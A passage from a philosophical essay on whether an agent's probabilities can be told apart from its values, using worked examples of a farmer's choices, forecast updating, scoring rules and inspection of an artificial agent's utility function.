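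The weights an agent gives to possible worlds respond to evidence much as probabilities do, even if they began as values. But *PSA* (2026), a forum post about the debate, calls the caring view "a bit unmotivated", because intuitively our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on what we prefer. If only one world exists, a woman who gives rain a low weight because she dislikes it will sometimes get wet, so the view is most attractive to people who already believe that all possible worlds exist.

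If Dai is right, a prior is a set of values, so anyone who adopts Solomonoff's prior adopts particular values. This is much closer to the goal reading than anything that follows from inductive risk or the measurement of accuracy. But the weights determine only how much each world matters, not what would make it better or worse. The seeker and the avoider could give the worlds the same weights, and one would still try to find the prize while the other tried to avoid it. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the weights, so someone who adopts only the rule adopts none of these values.

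### What choices leave out

A receipt for £12 doesn't show whether a customer bought three melons at £4 or four at £3, but he still bought a definite number of melons. Similarly, the two observers' failure to agree about the farmer doesn't show that she has no definite opinion about the weather. That would follow only if having a belief were nothing more than being disposed to make certain choices. Some economists and philosophers hold this view, but someone who doesn't can look for other evidence of what she believes.

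Watching how she responds to news helps less than one might expect in telling her beliefs from her values. Suppose a forecast that is right 80% of the time predicts a wet summer. The first observer updates her probability of a wet summer from 0.5 to 0.8, so the drain is now worth 6.4 and the pump 2. The second updates it from 0.8 to about 0.94, so the drain is worth about 4.7 and the pump about 1.5. Both observers therefore predict that she will find the drain 3.2 times as good as the pump. Their disagreement remains because Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each state by the same likelihood in both descriptions.

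A long record is more revealing. Suppose half the summers over several decades are dry. If she began with a probability of 0.2 for a dry summer and learned from the weather, her probability should rise towards 0.5. At 0.5, the pump would be worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 to her and the drain 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so she would find the pump five times as good. If she still finds it only 1.25 times as good, the second observer must suppose that she hasn't learned from decades of weather. That is possible, but hard to believe if she learns normally about prices, seeds and neighbours.

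Someone could also ask her how likely a dry summer is. Paying her for accuracy wouldn't help tell the two accounts apart. Suppose she loses money in proportion to the squared error of her forecast. If the first observer is right, she should report 0.5. If the second is right, she believes the probability is 0.2, but money matters 2.5 times as much to her in a dry summer and 0.625 times as much in a wet one. The two errors then have weights of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so she should again report 0.5. Her answer distinguishes the two accounts only if she gives it sincerely, without weighing what each possible answer would earn her. People often answer this way, especially when a friend asks about the weather.

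An engineer can look inside a machine like the seeker, whose formula keeps beliefs and utilities separate. She can swap in the avoider's utility function and check that this changes only the choice of box, not the predictions. An agent whose planner ignored its goals would open the same box after the swap. A critic could still describe the seeker with different probabilities and compensating utilities, but those numbers wouldn't match anything the machine uses to predict what its camera will show.

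This kind of inspection doesn't rule out every odd description. If the engineer reverses all the utilities, an agent that pursues its goal well and an agent that pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible will change their behaviour in the same way. The difference between these two descriptions may be only verbal. Programmers often store penalties instead of rewards and have a program choose the smallest, and people don't take this to mean that the program's goal is to be penalised.

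We have no formula for the human brain, and it may not separate beliefs from values so neatly. If Ngo's model is right, a runner's drive to win slightly affects her opinion of how well training works, and looking inside her head would reveal a single estimate influenced by both the evidence and her drive. An observer could still estimate the drive's influence by showing her the results of a thousand other runners, or by asking what she would advise a stranger to do. If she thinks training would help a stranger less than it would help her, and can't explain why, part of her confidence probably comes from wanting to win.
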